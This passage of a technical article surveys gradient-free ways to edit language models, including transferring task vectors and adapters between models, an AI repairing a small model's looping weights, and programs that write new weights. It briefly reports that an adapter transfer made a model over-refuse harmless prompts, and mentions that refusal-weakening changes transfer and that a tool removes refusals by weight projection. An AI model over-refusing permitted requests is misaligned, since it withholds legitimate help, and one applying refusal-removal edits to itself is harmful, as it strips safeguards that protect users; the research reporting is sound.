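If both finetuning runs use the same questions, the changes they share, such as adapting to the topic, largely cancel, as shared features do when one subtracts activations from matched pairs. This method needs two rounds of gradient training for every behaviour, whereas the training-free task vectors described earlier need no finetuned model.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (ICLR 2026) tested the method on sycophancy and harmful behaviour. It often generalised further than activation steering, and gave stronger control on inputs unlike the training data before general abilities declined. When finetuning on a task had made a model more sycophantic or made it refuse too rarely, the method partly reversed this while keeping the gains on the task. However, it can still seriously damage a model's abilities, as it did to the hallucinating Llama's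 mathematics in Perin and colleagues' tests.

### Carrying a change into a different model

Adding a task vector to a model whose original training was different usually achieves little, even if the weight matrices have the same shapes. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) tried this with two image classifiers of identical design in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*. Average accuracy on eight tasks rose only from 60.3% to 60.6%, while finetuning reached 92.3%. Networks trained separately store similar information along different directions, so a task vector from one doesn't change the corresponding directions in the other.

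Their method, Theseus, translates the directions first. It runs the same inputs through both original models and records what goes into and out of each linear layer. For each layer it finds a matrix $T_{\text{in}}$ that turns the source model's input activations into the target model's as closely as possible, and a matrix $T_{\text{out}}$ that does the same for the outputs. These matrices may rotate activations but not stretch them, a restriction that gives a closed-form solution known as orthogonal Procrustes alignment. The translated change is

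$$\tau_{\text{target}} = T_{\text{out}}\,\tau_{\text{source}}\,T_{\text{in}}^\top.$$

From right to left, the formula converts the target's input into the source's directions, applies the source's change and converts the result back. Suppose the target stores the source's two coordinates in the opposite order, and the source's change adds three times the first input to the second output:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

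The translated version correctly adds three times the second input to the first output.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on the eight image tasks, with the recovered fraction $R$ against a target model finetuned directly:

| Difference between the models | Unedited target | Theseus | Finetuned target | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data only | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 | 0.47 |
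| Target has wider layers and other training data | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 0.34 |
| Target has more layers and wider ones | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 | 0.32 |

Theseus therefore lost between half and two thirds of the gain from finetuning. Finetuning the source model used gradient steps, but the transfer itself used only forward passes and some labelled data to choose the strength.

The language results look better but are harder to interpret. Rinaldi and colleagues moved changes from a 3-billion-weight T5 model to a smaller one, then trained a new classifier on top of the frozen result. With 20 batches of data, this scored 79.9%, compared with 57.9% for a classifier on the unedited model and 87.9% for full finetuning. With 100 batches, the advantage over the unedited model shrank to 4 points. The transferred change is perhaps most practical as a starting point for finetuning. On the image tasks,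 a target model that started from it reached the same performance in 50 finetuning steps that otherwise took 150.

Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Command-V*, transfer a trained adapter instead of a weight change. Someone first trains a small ReFT adapter on a donor model, and this is where the gradients go. The adapter computes an addition $g(h)$ to the donor's residual stream. To use it in another model, the recipient, the method runs 1,030 general prompts through both and fits linear maps between their activations in each direction. While the recipient runs, its stream changes as follows:

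$$h \leftarrow h + C_{\text{back}}\,g(C_{\text{donor}}\,h)$$

The map $C_{\text{donor}}$ translates the recipient's activation into the donor's space, and $C_{\text{back}}$ translates the adapter's addition back. The method pairs layers at the same relative depth. Fitting all the maps for two Llama models took about six seconds on a laptop.

In one test, adapters were trained to make models better at refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreak prompts. An adapter from a 3-billion-weight Llama model cut successful attacks on the 8-billion-weight model from 36.9% to 20.4%. An adapter trained directly on the larger model reached 28.6%, which gives an $R$ of 1.98. But an earlier checkpoint from that direct training had reached 21.1%, and measured against it, $R$ is 1.04. Transferring an adapter from the larger model to the smaller gave an $R$ of 0.78.

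The transfer also made models refuse too much. On harmless prompts that resemble attacks, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 14.5%, compared with 8.6% after direct training. Changes that weaken refusals also transferred, most easily within a model family.

Wang and colleagues also transferred a habit of reasoning step by step before answering. This raised scores on multi-step arithmetic for every model they tested, sometimes by as much as direct training. However, up to 28.8% of responses broke the required answer format, and some were in the wrong language or contained nothing useful. Adapters trained on invented facts or common-sense questions barely helped the recipient, though they had helped the donor only modestly.

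The broken answers may be partly due to how the method fits its maps. The two Llama models have streams 3,072 and 4,096 numbers wide, so 1,030 prompts are too few to determine an unrestricted linear map. Such a map can fit those prompts very closely and still translate other activations badly. Rinaldi and colleagues saw a related problem in their image tests, where an unrestricted least-squares transfer fitted on one batch made the target model's accuracy 16 points lower than it was without the edit.

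A transfer needs no gradients at all if the source is a prompted model. With an extension of their closed-form method, Kwon and colleagues took the effect of 30 examples from a 72-billion-weight Qwen model and applied it to a 7-billion-weight one. The small model's average accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 73.6% when the effect came from its own activations. The result depended on how well the large model did the task. On sorting questions by type, where examples helped the large model less, the transfer lowered accuracy from 84% to 71%. (When a language model has written an edit as a program, running that program on another network is a further option.)

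### Changing only the output probabilities

Some methods leave both weights and activations alone and adjust the logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. Li and Wang's DeCoVec computes the logits with and without examples in the prompt and adds a multiple of the difference to the logits of a prompt that already has examples. This raised average accuracy by up to 5.5 points over ordinary prompting with examples, but the model still has to process the examples at run time. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) imitates finetuning on one author's writing. The method measures the model's errors on the author's past texts and estimates how correcting them would shift the logits for a new prompt. To do this without backpropagation, it runs the model ten times with random parts switched off and measures how the predictions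 for the past texts and the new prompt vary together. With a Qwen model, the average overlap with the author's real text on three writing tasks was 0.335, compared with 0.321 for finetuning, and Zhang, Ni and colleagues estimate that the method used less than 7% as much computation. With a Llama model the scores were 0.287 and 0.259, but finetuning also scored below two lightweight baselines, which suggests that it was poorly tuned.

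## Letting a language model repair another model's weights

The methods so far apply a formula that researchers chose in advance. In weight-space programming, a language model chooses the method as well as the numbers. The post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-documented case, an MIT experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edit raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by about 40 points. Within three weeks of the post, other people had re-run the experiment, analyzed the edit's components and built versions that needed fewer resources.

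They could do this because Takehi and colleagues released nearly everything. According to *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), the files include every prompt and reply, all the code Astra ran, the output it received and the exact change to the weights.

### What Astra was given

Astra worked in a Python session where it could read and change any of Qwen's weights. It could also run the model up to 50 times, on practice problems or texts of its own choosing. Each run, or "forward pass", could cover a whole batch, so Astra could test more than 50 texts in total. The rules forbade gradients and training loops. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt asked for better mathematics and mentioned looping as a possible problem, but didn't say how to fix it.

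In thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches the token limit, which Takehi and colleagues set at 32,768 per answer. *Tree-Ising* (2026), which tests ways of repairing such models, found that nearly all answers cut off at the limit were loops. Most of the eight-token sequences in the last 2,000 tokens of these answers had appeared earlier in the same answer.

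### From repetition loops to a rank-one edit

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, uses the logs to reconstruct what Astra did. In Astra's first practice runs, 85 of 96 answers ran to the length limit. Astra then wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a piece of productive reasoning with a looping version of the same reasoning. It ran all eight texts through the model and took the difference between the mean activations of the looping and productive texts at one layer. Scaled to length one, this difference is the loop direction $v$. Four pairs is few by the usual standards, but the pairs were closely matched. This part took about 15 minutes.

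Astra next changed how much the model writes along $v$. Let $W$ be the last matrix of an MLP and $h$ its input, which holds one activation for each of the MLP's 3,584 neurons. Column $w_j$ of $W$ is what neuron $j$ writes to the stream, and $v \cdot w_j$ is the part of it that points towards looping. The edit subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of that part:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \alpha\,(v \cdot w_j)\,v$$

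If $c_j = \alpha\,(v \cdot w_j)$ for the columns that change and $c_j = 0$ for the rest, the whole edit is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - v c^\top, \qquad W_{\text{new}}h = Wh - (c \cdot h)\,v.$$

Like any rank-one edit, this one moves the stream along a single direction, $v$, by an amount $c \cdot h$ that depends on how active the edited neurons are at that moment.

The matrix from the two-number example shows the effect. Let $v = (0, 1)$ and edit only the first column, with $\alpha = 6$. That column is $(1, 1)$, so $c = (6, 0)$ and

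$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $h = (1, 2)$, the output moves from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, -7)$, which is 6 further away from looping. For $h = (0, 2)$, where the first neuron is off, the output stays at $(0, -2)$.

With $\alpha = 1$ on every column, this is the projection that Glass and colleagues used to remove refusal. A larger $\alpha$ reverses the sign of what the neurons write along $v$. Astra found the best setting by trial and error, editing layers 15 and 19 and testing each version on a new batch of practice problems:

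| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| Random direction (control) | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

Because the batches differed, the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the random direction clearly had much less effect than the loop direction. For the final edit, Astra chose the 64 neurons in each of the two layers that wrote most along $v$ on looping text. Each neuron's column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covers $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$ weights, about 0.015% of the model.

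Astra used 28 of the 50 passes, over about 8 hours, to choose the columns and the strength. It used the last 17 passes to re-test the edit without changing it. The full run took 20.3 hours and 80 Python executions, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), which cites the trade magazine R&D World.

### Results by number of forward passes

Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra smaller budgets. Besides MATH-500, they used IFEval, a test of following instructions:

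| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 | Answers at the token limit (MATH-500) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 93.0% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 87.2% | 49.0% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 86.4% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 62.3% |

With 50 passes, the score on GSM8K also rose, from 13.8% to 67.1%. The edit evidently wasn't specific to competition mathematics.

The 25-pass run barely reduced the loops and did worse on IFEval than the 10-pass run. As Maier notes, Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once per budget, so nobody knows how much of the jump at 50 passes came from the larger budget and how much from luck. Someone who gave Astra the same task might get the 14% edit. Skianis and Likas's experiments also suggest that results vary between runs, since 4 of 18 runs by one editor never finished.

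The edit is far more dependable than the process that produced it. An engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, rebuilt the edited model from the logs, and it scored 51.0%. Barry measured 50.9%, and Novaknown reports that Jonathan Coletti measured 50.2% in a replication.

Takehi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Only 8.5% of its answers hit the limit before editing. Astra's best edit raised Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%, a gain Astra reported as "not established". The result fits Takehi and colleagues' explanation that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Gemma is a rather weak control, though, because it has a third as many weights as Qwen and may have had little hidden mathematical ability for an edit to uncover, whether or not it looped.

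### The same model with thinking switched off

The most damaging objection concerns the 7.9% starting point. Qwen ships this model with thinking mode off, and its documentation warns that the model is prone to loops when thinking is on. Novaknown describes a re-run that the GitHub user carlostoledo1891 posted in the project's log repository on 3 November. The user first repeated the original test of the unedited model and got nearly the same result: it scored 7.2%, and 93.1% of answers hit the token limit. The user then switched thinking off, used Qwen's recommended settings for that mode and kept the limit of 32,768 tokens. The unedited model now scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how answers are counted. Only 6 of 2,000 answers ran out of tokens, compared with about 1,860 before.

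Coletti's replication covers all four combinations on MATH-500:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited | 50.2% | 43.6% |

The edit's gain fell from 42.8 points to 4.4 when measured against the better of the two unedited settings. With Qwen's default setting, the edited model was slightly worse than the original. With thinking off, the edit lowered MATH-500 by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3), GSM8K by 1.4 and IFEval by 1.7.

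Takehi and colleagues reply in their Q&A that they tested "a reasonable setting where the model loops", and that switching thinking off raises the starting score but doesn't fix the weights. This is a fair defence if the experiment tests whether a language model can find and repair a fault, because that requires a faulty network. But it does little to justify the opening summary, where they present the jump from 7.9% to 48.1% as making Qwen better at mathematics.

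The thinking settings are also open to criticism. For competition mathematics in thinking mode, Qwen recommends a limit of 81,920 tokens and a temperature (the setting for randomness in choosing words) of 1.0. Takehi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6. More randomness might have broken some of the loops, although earlier research suggests that it only partly hides them.

The thinking-off score also depends on the token limit. It dropped to 30.0% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and the GitHub user accepted that this figure reflects the limit as much as the model. The edit may have a larger real advantage on GSM8K, where the edited model scored 67% to 68% with thinking on and the unedited model scored 55.5% in one later test with thinking off. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different settings.

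### Activation steering in the weights

Wang and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego, show that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering that depends on context, so they argue that Astra did not invent a new way of editing. By the formula above, leaving the weights alone and adding $-(c \cdot h)\,v$ to the MLP's output at each token would have exactly the same effect as editing them. The direction $v$ comes from contrasting texts, as in other steering methods, and the dot product of the row $c$ with $h$ sets the strength.

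The algebra holds however one defines "native" weight editing. Takehi and colleagues contrast their approach with optimisers such as Adam, the standard algorithm for gradient training, and predict that language models will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them. An edit that follows a method from the steering literature is weak support for such a large prediction.

Treating the edit as steering also helped Wang and colleagues improve it. They kept Astra's direction but trained the sensor, which made the edit more effective. In Astra's version, $c$ is fixed by what the neurons already write along $v$, which may not be the best signal of an approaching loop.

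Astra did make one good decision, which was to build the direction from short invented texts. This worked substantially better than building it from Qwen's real answers, probably because the invented pairs were closely matched, while real looping and productive passages differ in many ways besides repetition.

### Replacing the search with a linear program

Barry noticed that the 8 hours Astra spent choosing $c$ went on a problem with a standard solution. The push should be strong on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones. Since the push is $c \cdot h$, both requirements are linear in $c$:

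$$\min_c \sum_j |c_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} c \cdot h_t \geq \delta & \text{for looping tokens } t \\ |c \cdot h_t| \leq \varepsilon & \text{for productive tokens } t \end{cases}$$

This is a linear program, which ordinary software solves routinely. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most of the $c_j$ to zero, so solving it selects the neurons as well as the strengths. For example, suppose there are two neurons, with $h = (1, 2)$ on a looping token and $h = (1, 0)$ on a productive one, and let $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The solution is $c = (0, 0.5)$, which leaves out the first neuron, the one equally active on both tokens.

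On real activations, no $c$ meets every condition, so Barry changed the program to allow violations but penalize them. After the first solution, Barry kept the eight neurons with the largest effect in each layer, fixed the others at zero, and solved again. Each solution took about a minute on a GPU.

| Model | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
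| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, Barry's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

(Astra's edit changed slightly fewer than 131,072 weights because some changes vanished in rounding.)

With Astra's direction, the linear program matched Astra's edit using an eighth of the weights. For the last row, Barry replaced Astra's texts with Qwen's own answers, labelled by a simple repetition detector, and took the difference in means as the direction. No language model helped choose that direction, and the result was only 3 to 4 points lower on the mathematics tests. Real answers therefore seem to hurt performance less here than in Wang and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because the linear program chooses a better sensor.

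Both versions still used layers 15 and 19, which Astra had found. Barry's method shows that conventional software can do the slowest part of the job once somebody knows which layers to edit, but not that the software would have found those layers. *Tree-Ising* tries to automate the choice of layers too, by combining it with the definition of the goal and the search for weight changes in one explicit optimisation. It preselects one possible change for each candidate weight, so the remaining decision is whether to make that change. For fixed activation statistics, these decisions split into a separate Ising problem for each output row. (An Ising model, borrowed from physics, is a set of two-way switches that influence one another in pairs.) A further step adjusts the overall strength and keeps the number of changed weights within a set limit.

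### How much Astra read from the weights

In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects that the original post mixes two different abilities. In some of the post's experiments, Astra had no tools and saw only the raw numbers of networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights, such as one that plays a simple game. In every experiment on a real language model, Astra wrote Python programs, and for Qwen it could also run the model. Yet the post's summary links "just by looking at the raw weights" to the Qwen result with the word "likewise".

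The results by budget support Honnibal. If Astra could identify the fault from the weights, 10 passes should have been plenty, but the runs with 10 and 25 passes left most of the loops in place. Another experiment in the same post also supports him. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to tell a sycophantic version of Gemma from a normal one using only the weights, and it failed in all four attempts. When Astra was shown the model's attention patterns on texts Astra had chosen, it was right all three times, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

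Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also thinks the two abilities should be treated separately, and finds the one without tools more interesting. A model small enough to run on a laptop could also do one of those reading tasks.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, tries to separate reading Qwen's weights from other kinds of analysis. Claude had the weights and two sets of practice problems in a Python session but was not allowed to run any part of the model, even on invented vectors. The prompt did not mention looping or the two layers. These rules don't fully separate reading from other analysis, because the tools could still have led Claude to a looping direction. The paper counts anything found that way as a finding made with a tool.

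Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, disputes Takehi and colleagues' description of Astra's abilities as well beyond what one would expect from humans or conventional algorithms. Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have taken the same steps: write texts that loop and texts that don't, subtract the activations, find the weights that contribute most to the difference, and trim them. Heretic, an open-source tool that removes refusals from models, already follows much the same procedure.

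Qwen runs out of tokens because it loops. Goedecke instead says that it begins to loop only after 32,000 tokens and so fails only on longer problems. With thinking off, the same model finished nearly every problem within the limit. The mistake doesn't affect the main argument, because the recipe is the same either way.

No one has timed a researcher on the task without access to Astra's answer, so the claim that a human could do it is still a judgement. I find it hard to doubt because every step has a precedent, but requiring a model to do something no human could is a high bar. A model that does a competent researcher's work unattended in 20 hours is still useful to people who don't have a researcher available. Honnibal makes the same point and adds that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all of these tasks.

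### A finetuning baseline

Unlike these critics, Syed (2026) compared the edit with finetuning, in *A Bias in Disguise*. The finetuning changed either about as many weights as Astra's edit or far fewer. To create the training data, Syed had the unedited model answer 7,498 training problems four times each with thinking off. Syed kept up to two correct answers per problem, for a total of 7,111, then moved the reasoning in each into the thinking section and added the marker that closes it. Syed calculated gradients for every weight on this data, selected the weights with the largest total gradients, and trained only those.

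The table shows MATH-500 scores with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A correct final answer counts even if the model never closed its thinking section.

| Model | Weights edited or trained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 0 | 15.4% |
| Unedited, thinking off | 0 | 41.0% |
| Astra's edit | 131,072 | 18.9% |
| Finetuned, weights with the largest gradients | 140 | 39.0% |
| Finetuned, weights with the largest gradients | 1,398 | 42.9% |
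| Finetuned, random weights | 1,398 | 16.3% |
| Finetuned, weights with the largest gradients | 139,750 | 45.5% |
| Finetuned, random weights | 139,750 | 43.4% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 409 million | 41.0% |

Training 140 weights was nearly enough to match the model with thinking off. The runs took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples worked almost as well as 7,111. Training a random set of about 0.015% of the weights, the size of Astra's edit, also stopped the loops, so the edit's small size doesn't show that Astra chose the weights precisely. The choice of weights mattered only for much smaller edits.

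Syed's training didn't add much ability either. With thinking off, the finetuned models scored 40.2% to 41.4%, the same as the unedited model. The repair carried over to GSM8K, where the score with thinking on rose from 13.6% to 56.1%. It didn't help on HumanEval, a programming test, where the score went from 27.4% to 23.8%, while Astra's edit reached 32.3%. HumanEval has only 164 questions, so these differences may be due to chance.

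### A constant push and a variable one

Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms in its linear layers, so a developer can't simply write a constant steering vector into a bias. Gradient descent found a way round this. In each of the first three layers, at least one input to the attention output matrix has almost the same value at every token. In the third layer, one such input averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of only 0.067. Changing the matrix column for that input by $\Delta$ adds about $-2.688\,\Delta$ to the stream, whatever the text. If several such inputs $i$ have averages $\mu_i$ and column changes $\Delta_i$, the layer gains approximately the constant vector

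$$b = \sum_i \mu_i\,\Delta_i.$$

Of the 1,398 weights, 888 were in four columns of this kind. Syed then trained only those four columns and compared the result with adding three constant vectors to the unedited model while it ran. On 96 problems, the trained model scored 42.7%, the model with the vectors 45.8% and the unedited model alone 11.5%. The vectors matched the accuracy of the training but closed fewer answers (57 against 69). This check covers only the four-column version, and the rest of the larger edits may work differently.

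The 64 neurons in Astra's edit wrote 40% to 56% more along the loop direction on looping answers than on finished ones, and the strength varied considerably from token to token. The edit is also almost perpendicular to the vectors that Syed's training produced. The two repairs therefore have little in common beyond stopping loops, and they affect the length of answers very differently.

Syed next tested both with the original limit of 32,768 tokens and the original sampling settings, including a presence penalty, which discourages the model from reusing tokens. Here an answer counts only if it is both finished and correct:

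| Model | Score | Answers at the token limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Finetuned, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Finetuned, 139,750 weights | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
| The same change at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's edit plus the 139,750-weight change | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |
| Astra's edit plus that change at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |
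| Astra's edit plus that change at quarter strength | 59.8% | 20.9% | 17,483 |

Astra's edit beat the finetuned models by about 6 points, but only because it had so many tokens to use. With a limit of 4,096 tokens it scored 6.7%, against 39.5% for the 1,398-weight finetune, and it was still behind at 16,000. Measured against that finetune, the recovered fraction is 0.13 in the earlier test with 4,096 tokens. At 32,768 tokens it is about 1.2, counting unfinished answers and using the starting score of 7.9% from Takehi and colleagues. The first figure matters more to a developer who pays for every token, and the second to one who needs the best answer.

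The edited model answered 76.8% of its finished problems correctly, compared with 52.2% for the finetuned model. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves how the model reasons. But some of the difference in accuracy must come from selection, because the edited model finished only 67.8% of its answers, and the problems it didn't finish were probably harder. Having more room to check its work could explain much of the rest.

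At full strength, the finetuned change made the model stop too early to benefit from long reasoning. With the change at half strength and combined with Astra's edit, the model finished 91.8% of its answers and got 67.8% of those right, for a score of 62.2% with about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. That score is at least 10 points above the unedited model's with thinking off in the GitHub re-run, so the combination improves the score more than turning thinking off would.

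Syed chose the half strength from three values using MATH-500 itself, so the 62.2% is somewhat optimistic. The quarter-strength version also beat Astra's edit, by 7.7 points, so the advantage doesn't depend on a single setting. But these results come from one small model with an unusually bad looping problem, and Syed tested the combination at the full token limit only on MATH-500.

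## Installing abilities the model lacks

The Qwen repair brought out mathematical ability that the model already had. Adding an ability is a harder test, and most of the methods so far aren't meant to do it. A steering vector strengthens something the model already represents, and copying a skill from a prompt works only if the model can already follow the prompt. WeightCode, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most direct attempt to install new behaviour without gradients.

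### How WeightCode works

In WeightCode, a language model writes a program $p$ that calculates new weights for another network:

$$W' = p(W, I)$$

Here $W$ stands for the network's current weights and $I$ for the information available about the new task, such as a rule, a few demonstrations or some labelled examples. Claude Opus 5.5 writes the program in a Python session where it can inspect the weights and run the network. The program may use activation averages, matrix decompositions and closed-form fits, but not gradients. It may change at most 20% of the weights.

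Opus gets eight checks per session. Each check runs one version of the edit on inputs that Opus hasn't seen and returns the number of new-kind inputs the edit fixes minus the number it breaks, along with the same count for old inputs. The protocol keeps the version with the highest total, as long as the net loss on old inputs stays within a limit. For image classifiers the limit is 20 out of 4,000, so a version with +800 on noisy images and −30 on clean ones fails, while one with +500 and −10 passes. If no version passes, the network stays unchanged.

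### New behaviour from existing parts

SCAN tests whether a small Transformer can translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one variant, the training data includes the verb "jump" only on its own, and the network gets every unseen combination, such as "jump twice", wrong. Li and colleagues gave Opus the grammar of the commands, 64 old commands and the one training example for "jump". Opus wrote a program that changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the unseen combinations from 0% to 99.8%, without changing accuracy on old commands.

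The edit moves the vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run", so that the network combines "jump" with other words as it would any verb. With this change alone, the network outputs one of the three old actions wherever it should jump. The program therefore also writes an output row for the jump action, which gives that action the highest score when the other three are about equally likely. The edit sets 257 weights in total, 128 in the word vector, 128 in the output row and one for the row's bias.

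Finetuning on the same few examples gained at most 1.2 points. Finetuning on many commands generated from the grammar reached 99.6% but changed 152,718 weights. The recovered fraction relative to that model is 1.00. In a second variant, the network had to learn to turn "around right" after seeing only "around left". The program raised accuracy from 17.6% to 89.6% and finetuning on generated commands reached 100%, so the recovered fraction is 0.87. The generated commands included some of the test commands, which helped finetuning in both comparisons.

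In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, a network had learned to walk to a named object but never to pick one up. From eight demonstrations, Opus wrote a program that raised success at picking up objects from 0% to 98.4% without harming performance on the old task. The program copies the vectors for "go" and "to" into those for "pick" and "up", which triggers the network's existing navigation. It also builds a detector from unused units that fires when the named object is directly ahead and triggers the pickup action. Imitation training on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% within the limit on damage to the old task, and full imitation training produced no acceptable model even from 256 demonstrations.

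These new behaviours rely mostly on existing computation. The SCAN network could already combine verbs with other words, and the BabyAI network could already navigate.

### Gates that correct for noise

Li and colleagues also tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. This is arguably closer to releasing an ability than adding one, since the classifier recognises the same objects in clean pictures, but it allows the fullest comparison with finetuning. Every method got 64 labelled corrupted images and 64 labelled clean ones, under the same checks and damage limit. The eight finetuning methods included full finetuning, LoRA at two ranks, training only the last layer, and variants that penalise drifting from the original model. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The net gain is the improvement on corrupted images plus the change on clean ones,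 in percentage points:

| Corruption | Two WeightCode programs | Best of eight finetuning methods | Best simple fixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10.5 and 17.6 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Low contrast | 8.8 and 14.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

The clearest account of how such an edit works comes from a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Noise shifts the activations for each patch of the picture in a consistent direction. The program measures this shift, finds two MLP units that do almost nothing on clean pictures, and turns them into a gate:

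$$g(z) = \mathrm{GELU}\big(k(d \cdot z - t)\big) - \mathrm{GELU}\big(k(d \cdot z - t) - K\big)$$

Here $z$ is the input to the MLP, $d$ is the noise direction, $t$ is a threshold, and $k$ and $K$ set the steepness and height. GELU is the network's own nonlinearity, which is roughly 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. With $k = 1$, $t = 2$ and $K = 3$, $g$ is about 0 when $d \cdot z = 1$, about 1 when $d \cdot z = 3$, and about 3 when $d \cdot z$ is above 5. The units' output weights then subtract the measured shift in proportion to $g$. This stores a conditional steering vector in the weights, which a linear layer can't do because the condition requires a nonlinearity.

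The program puts gates in three blocks of the network. The gate in block 2 opened on 99.5% of noisy patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Removing it cut the net gain from 31.8 to 10.1 points, and removing all three gates returned the network to its original accuracy. Holding the gates open for every input lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5 points. The same gate worked equally well in two random units of the block. A gate built from the difference in means between noisy and clean examples was nearly as good, with a net gain of 31.1 points.

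### Running the program again

Li and colleagues then tested five vision transformers of the same design that had started training from different random weights. Copying the original network's weight changes into these gave average gains of −1.4 to 0 points across ten edits. Rerunning the ten programs on each new network, with that network's own 64 labelled examples and no further calls to Opus, produced 83% to 110% of the original gains.

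Copying fails for the same reason that task vectors fail to carry over between separately trained models. The program instead finds the idle units and the noise direction separately in each network. On one of the new networks, it put the gates in blocks 2, 3 and 6 instead of 2, 4 and 6. Copying worked among ResNet-18 classifiers finetuned from the same ImageNet weights, where the copies kept 96% and 87% of the gain from rerunning.

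Reusability is a limited advantage over finetuning, because a finetuning recipe can also be rerun. The best recipe from the original network kept 89% of its gain for noise and 98% for contrast, although those gains were smaller to begin with.

A program also depends on the current state of the network. When Li and colleagues added the noise gates and then ran a contrast program written for the unedited network, the program took over the two units that held the block-2 gate, because they looked idle on clean pictures. Opus then wrote six new contrast programs for the edited network, and these avoided those units and left the noise correction almost unchanged.

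### What the writing model already knows

As in Skianis and Likas's experiments, the editor uses knowledge that finetuning lacks. Opus worked out the type of noise and its approximate strength from the 64 noisy pictures, without being told either.

In a control experiment, Li and colleagues gave Opus the examples, the checks and the network's code, but no weight values or outputs. Its noise program then gained 10.8 points instead of 31.8, which suggests that most of the original gain depended on inspecting the network. The contrast program's gain fell only from 18.0 to 11.2 points, still above the best finetuning method's 8.7 on the same images. Opus's general knowledge was therefore enough to beat finetuning on contrast, even without access to the weights or outputs.

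They also finetuned models using the exact process that generates the corruption, which the programs did not have. For contrast corruption, this raised finetuning's net gain from 7.9 to 10.2 points, still well below the program's 16.5. For noise, no finetuned model met the damage limit. Without the limit, finetuning reached 33.0 points, about the same as the program's 32.8, but lost 2.8 points on clean pictures.

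Much of WeightCode's lead therefore comes from the limit. The net gain already subtracts any loss on clean pictures, so the limit penalises that loss a second time. Developers who care only about net gain would sometimes do better with finetuning. With low-contrast images on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, finetuning without the limit gained 26.7 points, against 21.3 for the program. More data also closes the gap. On the vision transformer, full finetuning matched the noise program within the limit once it had 4,096 noisy images and as many clean ones. WeightCode therefore seems better when examples are scarce and almost no loss of existing accuracy is acceptable.

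### When the parts are missing

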